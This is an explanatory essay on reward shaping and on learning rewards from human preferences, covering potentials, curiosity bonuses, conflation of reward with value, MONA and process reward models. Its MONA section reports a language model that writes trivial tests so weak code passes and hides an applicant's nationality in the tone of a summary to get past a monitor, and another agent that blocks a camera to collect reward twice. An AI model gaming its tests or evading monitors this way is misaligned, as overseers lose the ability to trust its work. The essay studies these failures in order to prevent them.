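Researchers differ on what potential to use when a time limit cuts a training episode off. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set it to 0, because otherwise the discounted potential of the last state remains in the agent's return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential, because running out of time isn't a real ending. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the remaining term is at most 4 per cent of the largest potential, which seems small. With a limit of 20 steps, it could be as much as 82 per cent.

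### Potentials as starting values

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto recommend putting a designer's knowledge into the agent's starting value estimates instead of its reward. Potential-based shaping has the same effect. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with value estimates higher by Φ. For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behavior is indistinguishable.

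The reason is visible in a single update. If the shaped critic's estimate is U, the bracket in its temporal-difference update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γU(s′) − U(s)

which is the ordinary bracket for a critic whose estimate is U + Φ. A poor potential therefore acts as a wrong first guess about value, which experience can correct.

Shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values only if the potential stays fixed, but designers often want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a changing potential still preserves the best policy, provided the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential that state had when the agent arrived. If a state had potential 2 on arrival and an update raises it to 3 before the agent leaves, the shaping reward must still subtract 2. If it subtracts 3, the amounts added and subtracted no longer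 cancel.

This matters more when the guidance changes during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the extra reward or other guidance in this way, and examines whether the old guarantees still hold under standard engineering practices such as replaying stored experience or rescaling rewards. For instance, a stored step may include a shaping reward computed from a potential that has since changed.

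### Advice that doesn't fit the form

People tend to give advice about actions, such as "go right or down", which is hard to express as a score for each state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed learning a suitable potential from the advice by training a second critic, with the sign of the advice reversed, to score pairs of states and actions. Once that critic has converged, the difference between successive potentials equals the advised bonus on average. They believed that starting the second critic at zero would preserve the best policy.

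Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Because this potential depends on the action, the term left after cancelling is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state and so can change which one looks best. Starting the second critic's score at zero doesn't help, because the term uses its current score. More simply, there had to be a flaw because a bonus for every move right or down makes cycling the best policy, so no method can reproduce that bonus exactly and leave the best policy unchanged.

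The original experiments used only good advice, which did speed up learning, so the problem went unnoticed. Behboudian and colleagues found a correction that restores the guarantee, but good advice no longer helped after the correction. They therefore turned to biasing the agent's choices and fading the bias out.

### Curiosity

A *curiosity bonus* rewards an agent for reaching states that are unfamiliar or that it can't predict. The bonus helps agents explore, but an agent can get stuck in front of a screen showing random pictures, which never become predictable. The bonus for a state also changes with what the agent has already seen, so it can't be calculated from a fixed score for each state.

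Forbes and colleagues give the agent the bonus and subtract it later. In the simplest version, the agent collects curiosity rewards as usual, and all of them are subtracted on the last step of the episode, each scaled up to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 earned 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 2.7. The discounted total of bonuses and deductions is then zero whatever the agent did. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on future actions, which excludes a few methods.

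A penalty at the very end can teach an agent that the end is bad, even when the end is the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the average bonus from each payment, and taking each bonus back after ten steps or after one. They tested these on a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a position shrank with each visit. These are the results in one setting, with γ = 0.995:

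| Curiosity bonus | Steps per episode after training | With the average bonus subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 | – |
| Plain | 60.5 | – |
| Taken back at the end | 636 | 51.8 |
| Taken back after ten steps | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| Taken back after one step | 634.5 | 36.3 |

With the plain bonus, the agent learned to solve the task but also to delay, because each delay earned it a little more reward. Taking the bonus back removed nearly all of the delay in three cases and about a third of it in a fourth. In the other two cases, the agent learned nothing useful, even though the guarantee that the best policy stays the same applies to them too.

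In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced during training. For example, the potential can count the different states the agent has visited. They proved that no final policy can exploit such a potential if it can only rise and has an upper limit. Once the count reaches its limit B, every step gives the same bonus, γB − B, whatever the agent does, so the bonus can't favour any behaviour. They converted a standard curiosity bonus to this form to deal with the random screen.

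They explain the screen by arguing that a bonus should track how much the agent's information will help it earn reward later. Searching an empty part of a maze helps because the agent can then look elsewhere, but seeing random pictures doesn't help, however surprising they are.

### What happened in experiments

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated version of a humanoid robot from MIT, whereas much of the earlier work had used grids or other simple tasks. A neural network controlled ten leg joints, and the base reward was mainly for following commands to run and turn at given speeds. The researchers added three shaping terms, for staying upright, keeping the body near a height of 0.6 metres, and holding the legs symmetrically. Some agents got these terms directly as reward,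 some got them in potential form, and some got only the base reward. Each version had ten training runs.

All three versions ended up running about equally well, and the potential form learned only slightly faster. Its clearer benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the base reward alone. The researchers also varied the weight on each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its chosen value, and the potential version was far less sensitive to these changes. Large direct rewards made the robot run worse in order to maximise the shaping term, particularly the one for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

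The difference in size between the two rewards explains much of this. The direct height term had a weight of 2, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that held the target height forever could collect a discounted total of 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200 from it. In potential form, with a weight of 1, the same term could contribute at most 1. Robots trained with the direct reward ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target the designers had picked by hand. Robots trained with the potential averaged 0.639 metres and earned a higher total base reward.

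The guarantee did not strictly apply to these robots. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the proper shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the robots also received 1 per cent of the new state's potential as ordinary reward on every step. The change is small, but it shows that engineers will sometimes give up the exact form when it interferes with learning.

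Müller and Kudenko investigated one reason why shaping can hinder learning. They gave an agent the ideal potential, V*, on a 25 by 25 grid. When its action values all started at 0, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or at −1, it hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the best action earns exactly 0 and the others earn less. If the values start at 1, every action earns less than its estimate, so the estimate drops and the agent switches to another action, trying them all repeatedly. If they start at −1, a poor action can still earn more than −1, which raises its estimate above those of untried actions, so the agent may keep choosing it.

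One remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final one, whose potential stays at 0. This changes the reward on each step before the last by a fixed amount, which the designer can choose to match the agent's starting estimates and the usual reward. In grid tests with γ = 0.95 where only the goal gave a reward, the agent did not learn the best policy within 250,000 steps unless the constant was matched in this way.

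When every step instead gave a reward of -1, the right constant worked in some runs and failed completely in others. With starting estimates of 0, this constant lowers all the potentials by 20, so any step that ends an episode earns about 20 extra reward, even if the episode ends only because time ran out. Some agents kept returning to where time had run out before.

They also tried the method with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the potential was the car's speed and every step gave a reward of -1. Shifting the potential to add 1 to each step's reward gave the most reliable learning over ten runs. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, shifts in that direction kept performance close to zero. All these potentials are equivalent under the theorem, but they clearly led to different learning results.

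Khabibullaev and Dandekar reported a similar gap after 160 training runs, having fixed the tests and measures in advance. Their agents saw only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 patch of a 9 by 9 grid. On the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with one based on straight-line distance or with no shaping. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping. The researchers also gave 20 agents a bonus for progress with no penalty for going back, and none learned the task.

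On a grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the small view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward a negative potential gives for standing still. But the looping continued when they shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized, so its cause remains unclear. Potential-based shaping removes any long-run gain from looping, but agents can still loop.

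### What the theorem does not cover

**Policies that are not optimal.** Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the theorem, but training may stop at a policy that is not optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. A potential can also mislead a planner with limited foresight. Suppose the goal is behind a wall and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. A planner that looks three steps ahead will stay at the wall whenever the way round begins with more than three steps away from the goal. The potential affects this planner's behaviour because it acts as the critic, estimating the value of the states where the lookahead ends.

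Shaping changes what the critic has to learn from V to V − Φ, which may be harder for a neural network, especially if the potential Φ depends on information missing from the network's input. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents had this problem because the researchers calculated Φ from the whole map. The exact equivalence also fails if the software rescales rewards during training, as theirs did. The theorem also doesn't prevent a critic from overestimating the value of a state the agent has never visited.

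Potential-based shaping keeps a designer from adding a new fault to the reward function, but it can't remove an existing one, because it preserves the best policy for whatever reward function the designer started with. If circling in the lagoon earns OpenAI's boat the most points, it will still earn the most after the designer adds any potential. The same is true for the robot that waves its arm through the doorway sensor.

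**Situations unlike training.** Policies that are equally good in training can behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the goal is always in the bottom right corner of the grid during training. Going to the goal and going to that corner then earn identical rewards at every step, with or without shaping, so both policies are optimal in the theorem's sense. If someone moves the goal after training, an agent that learned to go to the corner will still walk there efficiently and stop. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the reward in training was right. The same problem arises with the flags, because the potential gives equal rewards for the same path whether the agent collects flags to reach the goal or for their own sake.

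## Learning a reward from human judgments

Potential-based shaping can't fix a bad reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. People can recognise a helpful answer or a graceful walk, but no formula captures either. Engineers therefore often show people samples of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and train a neural network, the *reward model*, to give more reward to the behaviour people chose. They then train the agent using the network's output as a proxy reward.

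The designer no longer has to invent bonuses, but reward and value can still be conflated. People judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to, and the reward model can turn that expectation into reward.

### Fitting a reward function to choices

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without giving them the score. A labeller compared two clips of an agent's play, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and marked which was better or that they were equally good. After each round of labelling, they trained a reward model on all the labels so far and used it to train the agent. The agent's new play supplied the next clips. A full run used 6,800 labels.

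Turning choices into rewards requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that the labeller adds up the reward in each clip and tends to pick the clip with the larger total. If R(A) is the total that the reward model gives to clip A, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the two clips have equal totals, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose total is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

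The formula counts only the reward earned within the clips. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives the example of a robot on a grid that earns a reward of 1 at a goal square and 0 everywhere else. If neither clip reaches the goal, both totals are 0 and the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip. But people would choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal. To fit that preference, the reward model must give reward to squares near the goal, although people valued those squares only as a way to reach it.

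Telling people not to look ahead may not help much. In chess, for example, it is hard to look at a position and ignore who is winning. Ibarz and colleagues told their human labellers to judge only the outcome visible in the clips, as Paul Christiano's team had in 2017. Yet *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites results from the 2017 work in which the learned reward functions reflected rewards that people anticipated.

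### The three-state example

It might seem harmless to reward an agent for being where people wanted it to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which the AAAI conference published in 2026, constructed a small environment where it is about as harmful as possible. It has three states:

- The *common state* gives a reward of 0.
- The *instrumental goal* gives a reward of −1.
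- The *terminal goal* gives a large reward, M.

The agent can choose "move" or "stay". Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or the instrumental goal indefinitely, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state. The designer wants to maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, and the best policy is always to move.

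Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
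|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

By the proxy, staying is almost five times as good as the intended policy. By the true reward, no policy is worse.

The same error is harmless if the terminal goal is easier to reach. Under the proxy, a circuit earns 21 and takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average, while staying earns 1 per step. Staying is therefore better only if 1/ε + 2 is more than 21, that is, if ε is below 1/19. With ε = 1/10, a circuit takes 12 steps and earns 1.75 per step, so an agent with the faulty reward still does what the designer wants. The danger of an error in a reward function depends on how often the agent can reach the real goal as well as on the size of the error.

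### A definition of conflation

To state the result generally, Marklund and colleagues need a value that works without discounting, so they use *relative value*, written V*. Under the best policy, it is the expected sum of each future reward minus the average reward per step. In the example, if we set the common state's relative value to 0, the instrumental goal's is −1 + 20 minus the average reward for two steps, or about 18.6. The terminal goal's is about 19.8.

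A proxy r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with V* if there are numbers c, k and β such that

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

with c positive and β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k allow for stretching or shifting the proxy, which doesn't affect which policy has the highest average. The *degree of conflation*, β, is the share of value in the mixture. At β = 1, the proxy is simply value.

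The proxy in the table has a degree of conflation of about 0.10. With the same M and ε, any degree above roughly 0.06 makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal. The instrumental goal's value is so much higher than its reward that mixing a small share of the value into the reward turns a penalty into a bonus.

### The three theorems

The first theorem shows that slight conflation can be enough for the worst outcome. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε to be below a third of the minimum degree and M to be above 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a minimum degree of 0.1, the proof needs ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

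This happens because, with ε = 1/100, no policy can spend more than about 1 per cent of its steps at the terminal goal, so even a reward of 20 there adds only about 0.2 to the average reward. The agent can spend all its time at the instrumental goal, so any mistaken reward there adds its full value to the average.

The second theorem explains how ordinary reward learning produces conflation. Suppose a person compares two one-step clips that start in the same state s, with one ending in state a and the other in state b. The person judges each clip by the reward received in s plus the value of the state where the clip ends. The chance of choosing the first clip is

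σ([r(s) + V(a)] − [r(s) + V(b)]) = σ(V(a) − V(b))

The reward model assumes that only reward matters, so it predicts

σ([r̂(s) + r̂(a)] − [r̂(s) + r̂(b)]) = σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b))

The prediction matches the person's choices only if r̂(a) − r̂(b) equals V(a) − V(b). With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals value plus a constant. This is conflation of degree 1, even though the person answered every question sincerely and the training procedure fitted the answers perfectly.

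The third theorem puts this learned reward into the three-state environment. If the person's expectations match V*, an agent that maximises the learned reward again earns a true average of −1. The result holds for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/100, M needs only to be above about 1.01. Even for ε = 1/2, where the terminal goal is easy to reach, an M of 2.34 is enough. Full conflation therefore does harm under much milder conditions than the small error in the table does.

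Longer clips contain more of the reward, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe failure in this case too, but their second and third theorems cover only one-step comparisons.

### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the example that they expect to matter more widely:

1. Some states give high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
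2. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

Their hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI learns its reward from people's choices between transcripts of therapy, it will probably earn reward for getting a patient through a short exercise. A cured patient leaves, so the cure can earn reward only once, while an uncured patient can do short exercises indefinitely. The most profitable policy may be to repeat them and never build up to the longer ones. (They also apply the argument to an agent whose task is to shut down.)

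The paper's first theorem applies only to its three-state example, and a general version is left to future work. The paper also describes its definition of conflation as probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. In the paper's other examples, "conflation" has an intuitive meaning that nobody has yet made precise. The theorems prove that slight conflation can be disastrous, but they don't show how often it is.

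### Evidence from games and from human teachers

The best-known experimental case comes from the Atari work by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. As Marklund and colleagues describe the result, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward function gave reward for being in this promising position, and the agent could keep collecting it by standing on the ladder indefinitely. It could collect the reward for completing the level only once, because that ends the game.

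The behaviour matches the three-state example closely, but the cause is less certain. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a program that chose between clips according to the game's real score. Marklund and colleagues don't specify whether human or program labels trained the reward model in the ladder case. If the program supplied the labels, no person's expectations were involved, and the network must have overrated the ladder for another reason, such as its resemblance to places where the agent does score points. The agent would still have treated a means as an end, but the second theorem would not explain why.

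(Van Roy's notes credit the ladder result to Christiano's 2017 paper. However, Ibarz and colleagues list Montezuma's Revenge among three games that they added to those used in earlier work.)

Another of the added games, Private Eye, gave a similar result. The agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and earned reward from the reward model without catching anyone. It sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think that the reward model also rewarded almost catching the suspect, which they regard as a separate fault.

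A 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues offers more direct evidence about how people teach with rewards and punishments. According to Marklund and colleagues, the study found that people often use reward to indicate how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that treats this feedback as ordinary reward can learn to stay in states that give no real reward.

For example, a person teaching an agent to walk to a goal might give 1 for each step towards it, meaning "right", and −0.5 for each step away, meaning "wrong". These signals are clear as instructions, but an agent that adds them up gains 0.5 every time it steps away and back, as the bicycle gained by circling. A person who is only commenting on each step has no reason to make the punishments large enough to prevent this.

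### Why adding up a forecast does harm

Value is a forecast of future reward, so an agent that receives it as reward on every step is rewarded repeatedly for the same future event. In the three-state example, the instrumental goal's relative value of 18.6 comes from the reward of 20 that is one step away. An agent that waits there for ten steps collects 186 without ever reaching the reward of 20.

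There are two ways to use the forecast without this problem. Training can pay the agent only for changes in the forecast, as potential-based shaping does, which with the ideal potential amounts to paying it the optimal advantage. Alternatively, training can keep the forecast itself as the score but never add scores together, so that the agent compares only the immediate results of its actions. At the instrumental goal, with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the results are as follows:

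| What the agent maximises | If it stays | If it moves on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, averaged over all future steps | 18.6 | 0.38 | Stay |
| Advantage, averaged over all future steps | −1.19 | 0 | Move on |
| Value of the next state only | 18.6 | 19.8 | Move on |

The same forecast leads to the worst policy in the first row and the best policy in the third. The mistake in this example is treating the numbers that the reward model learned as something to accumulate. The numbers themselves are fine, and so are the people's judgments.

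One proposed remedy changes how the learner interprets people's choices, so that the learned reward doesn't include value, the forecast of future reward. Others accept a signal that includes this forecast and change how the agent uses it.

### Separating reward from expectation

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a more realistic assumption about choices. They score a clip by the reward inside it plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

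score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T−1) + V(s_T)

They call this the *bootstrapped return*, because it resembles the estimate a planner makes when it stops looking ahead and uses a critic's value. Training fits both functions, r and V, to the same choices. In chess, V can then account for a preference for clips that end with the opponent's queen captured, so that r rewards only winning, which is all the person wants. The agent trains only on r.

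The person's expectations don't have to be right. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left comes back on the right may prefer a clip in which it goes left, away from the treasure. Under the new model, a high V at the left edge can explain this choice without a reward there. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the method recovers the person's real goals if a reward function can express them and the person imagines a future whose long-run pattern doesn't depend on where it starts.

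A test of the method used a grid of 25 squares and two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side, so they made different choices between clips. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

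That is a lot of data for 25 squares, and more than twice what Ibarz and colleagues used for a full run on a video game. Larger values slowed learning further because they obscured the differences in reward. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancelled out, but such clips may be hard to find in a complex environment.

Learning the reward depends on which clips the person compares as well as on the formula. In the one-step comparisons of the second theorem, r(s) cancels, so the person's choices contain no information about reward and no learning method could recover r from them. A designer therefore has to collect comparisons in which reward affects the choice, such as those between clips that take different routes to the same place.

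The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumed, which real people won't. Marklund and colleagues later warned that perfect separation may be too difficult. In the three-state example, even removing 90 per cent of the conflation from a reward function that started at degree 1 would leave 0.1, which is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal.

### Treating the learned signal as advantage

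In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) think instead that people choose between clips by comparing each with the best the agent could have done. In one of their examples, each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips both last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2. One clip follows the best route, and the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than it could have been. Most people would presumably prefer the first, although the totals are equal.

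If people choose in this way, the standard training procedure learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues studied what happens when an agent maximises the sum of this learned advantage. If the learned advantage is exact, the mistake doesn't harm the final policy, because the agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by taking the best action every time. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the highest possible total from later steps is also 0. This may explain why the standard method often works well despite modelling human choice poorly.

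An approximate advantage is less safe. When all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can't determine whether the best action scores 0, 1.5 or −1.5. Suppose every step in a task has a reward of −1. Stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and stepping back has an advantage of 0, so a loop of these two steps totals −2. If training adds 1.5 to every score, the same loop totals 1, and the agent can keep gaining reward without finishing the task. If training lowers the scores instead, every loop can have a negative total, so the agent tries to end the episode even when the task is to keep going.

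Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. Over 1,080 runs, they compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the action with the highest score in each state. The two types performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the highest total an agent could earn from a loop correctly predicted which type did better.

Knox and colleagues partly remedied this by continuing the clips after an episode had ended, with the agent remaining in a final state where nothing happens. The longer clips help determine the level of the scores, and they brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Forcing the best score to be exactly 0 removed the difference between the two kinds of agent. They advise against this in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged the clips by reward.

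A simpler approach is to take the highest-scoring action and never add the scores up. A constant error then makes no difference, because it raises or lowers every option equally. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT had in effect been doing this by treating each reply in training as a separate task and ignoring the scores of later replies. On this reading, the practice was sensible, but usually justified for the wrong reason. If so, a developer who starts adding up the scores over a whole conversation could introduce the looping problem into a reward model that had previously worked well.

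Unlike the method that separates reward from expectation, this approach depends on people having accurate beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy return to the person who thinks the grid wraps around. That person's choices imply that going left from the left edge is an excellent action, so an agent that follows the learned advantage keeps walking into the wall.

### Maximising only the immediate score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method that deliberately gives the agent a forecast as reward and prevents it from accumulating. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores each action partly by how useful it seems for the rest of the task. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

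immediate reward + approval

and training ignores all later scores, as if the discount factor γ were 0. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer's approval. It has no incentive to take an action now because it would make a later action score better, unless the overseer also sees the benefit.

MONA is meant to do more than prevent conflation. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind were concerned with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one, perhaps in a way the overseer can't detect. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

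In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which let bad code earn a high score. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests. MONA didn't reinforce easy tests, because the score for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests.

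In the second, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced its accuracy. With MONA, that change had almost no effect, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

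A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, and the model conveyed nationality only through tone. The penalty may not have caused this, because the model did the same in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment most closely resembles the problem of adding up a forecast. An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both into the hole and earn the reward twice. The agent also received approval, a forecast taken from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. An agent that maximised only the immediate reward plus this forecast did the task properly. When the researchers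 let it optimise over more steps, it learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the forecast made the one-step agent less reliable, but an agent optimising over some intermediate number of steps still did well without blocking the camera.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only plans that the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little reason to play it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and easier to correct by other means.

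MONA also leaves the agent free to exploit a single score. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It also has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA stops rewards based on the overseer's correct forecasts from adding up in harmful ways, but it can't correct a wrong forecast. If the overseer mistakenly thinks the instrumental goal is better than the terminal goal, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal.

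Improving the forecasts by checking how things turn out can bring the original problem back. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the job after each summary and used the resulting decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action, which rules out several automatic methods of scoring intermediate steps.

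## Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

Developers use several of those automatic methods to train language models to reason. A model working on a math problem writes out its steps and then an answer. A program can check the answer but not the steps, so if the answer is wrong, every step gets the same low score, even if the first nine were sound and only the tenth was a mistake. A *process reward model* is a second model trained to score each step, so that training can treat the sound steps differently from the mistake.

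### What a step's score means

To build a process reward model, developers collect worked solutions, split them into steps and label each step. They then train a network to predict each step's label from the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. The splitting can be crude. In *Stop Summation*, for example, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) started a new step at every blank line.

A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguishes two things the label can stand for:

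- **Correctness.** A person or another model marks whether the step is right. PRM800K, a widely used collection, has human marks on the steps of solutions to mathematics problems.
- **Value.** A model finishes the solution many times from that step, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 6 attempts out of 8 succeed, the step gets 0.75.

A correct step can still lower the model's chance of reaching the right answer. For example, a correct but roundabout substitution may lead to algebra that the model usually gets wrong. An incorrect step does little to lower that chance if the model nearly always notices and repairs the mistake.

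If the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, without discounting, the value of a partial solution is the probability that it will lead to a right answer. Giving that probability as a reward at every step again confuses reward with value. Labeling a step as correct doesn't involve predicting whether the final answer will be right. But a correct step is still only a means to the answer, and a model rewarded for each one can collect more reward by writing more of them.

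### Adding the scores up

The usual training objective is the expected sum of rewards over the whole response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) presents outcome rewards and step rewards as two cases of this objective. With an outcome reward, only the last term can be nonzero, so the sum equals the outcome reward. With step rewards, the sum includes every step's score. A developer who switches from one to the other changes what the model is trained to maximize, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

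Suppose a process reward model scores two responses. The first has ten "thinking" steps that restate the problem and list methods that might help. Each of these steps scores 0.8, and the wrong answer that follows scores 0.1. The second response has three sound steps that score 0.9 each, and the last step contains the right answer.

| How training combines the scores | Ten thinking steps, then a wrong answer | Three sound steps |
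|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Change from a starting chance of 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The failed response's scores add up to three times the successful one's, although every score is reasonable. The other three rules rank the responses correctly. The rule in the last row treats the scores as chances of success, so all but the first and last cancel out.

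The sum also depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the developer subtracts 0.85 from every score, the sums become −1.25 and 0.15, which are in the right order. But every step that would have scored 0.8 then lowers the sum by 0.05, so the model learns to write fewer of these steps, even on problems that need them. Knox and colleagues found that rewards learned from human preferences are also sensitive to an added constant.

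### PURE: using the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum with the minimum in a method they call PURE. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, so its scores represented correctness. The model did slightly better than the previous best on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. They then trained three versions of the Qwen language model on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Some runs used only the reward model's step scores, some used only verified answers, and others used step scores on every problem and verified answers on a random tenth of them, about 800.

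Training that added up the step scores collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Verified answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this.

In one response from training, the model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. Each step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The returns were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for every solution step. Training therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to stop after planning. When asked to evaluate a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven titled steps about which identities to apply and never calculated anything.

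PURE instead scores a response by its worst step. Developers already did this when using process reward models to choose among finished solutions, and Cheng and colleagues carried the rule over to training. If the worst step is number w, the return for step t is

G = the lowest score, if t ≤ w
G = 0, if t > w

The steps leading up to the worst one share the blame for it, and the steps after it make no difference. In practice, the software multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, and then adds as before:

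r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, the setting used in training, the ten thinking steps and the wrong answer total 0.11, and the three sound steps still total 0.9. At this setting, every step in the nine-step response became less likely, and the first wrong step fell the most.

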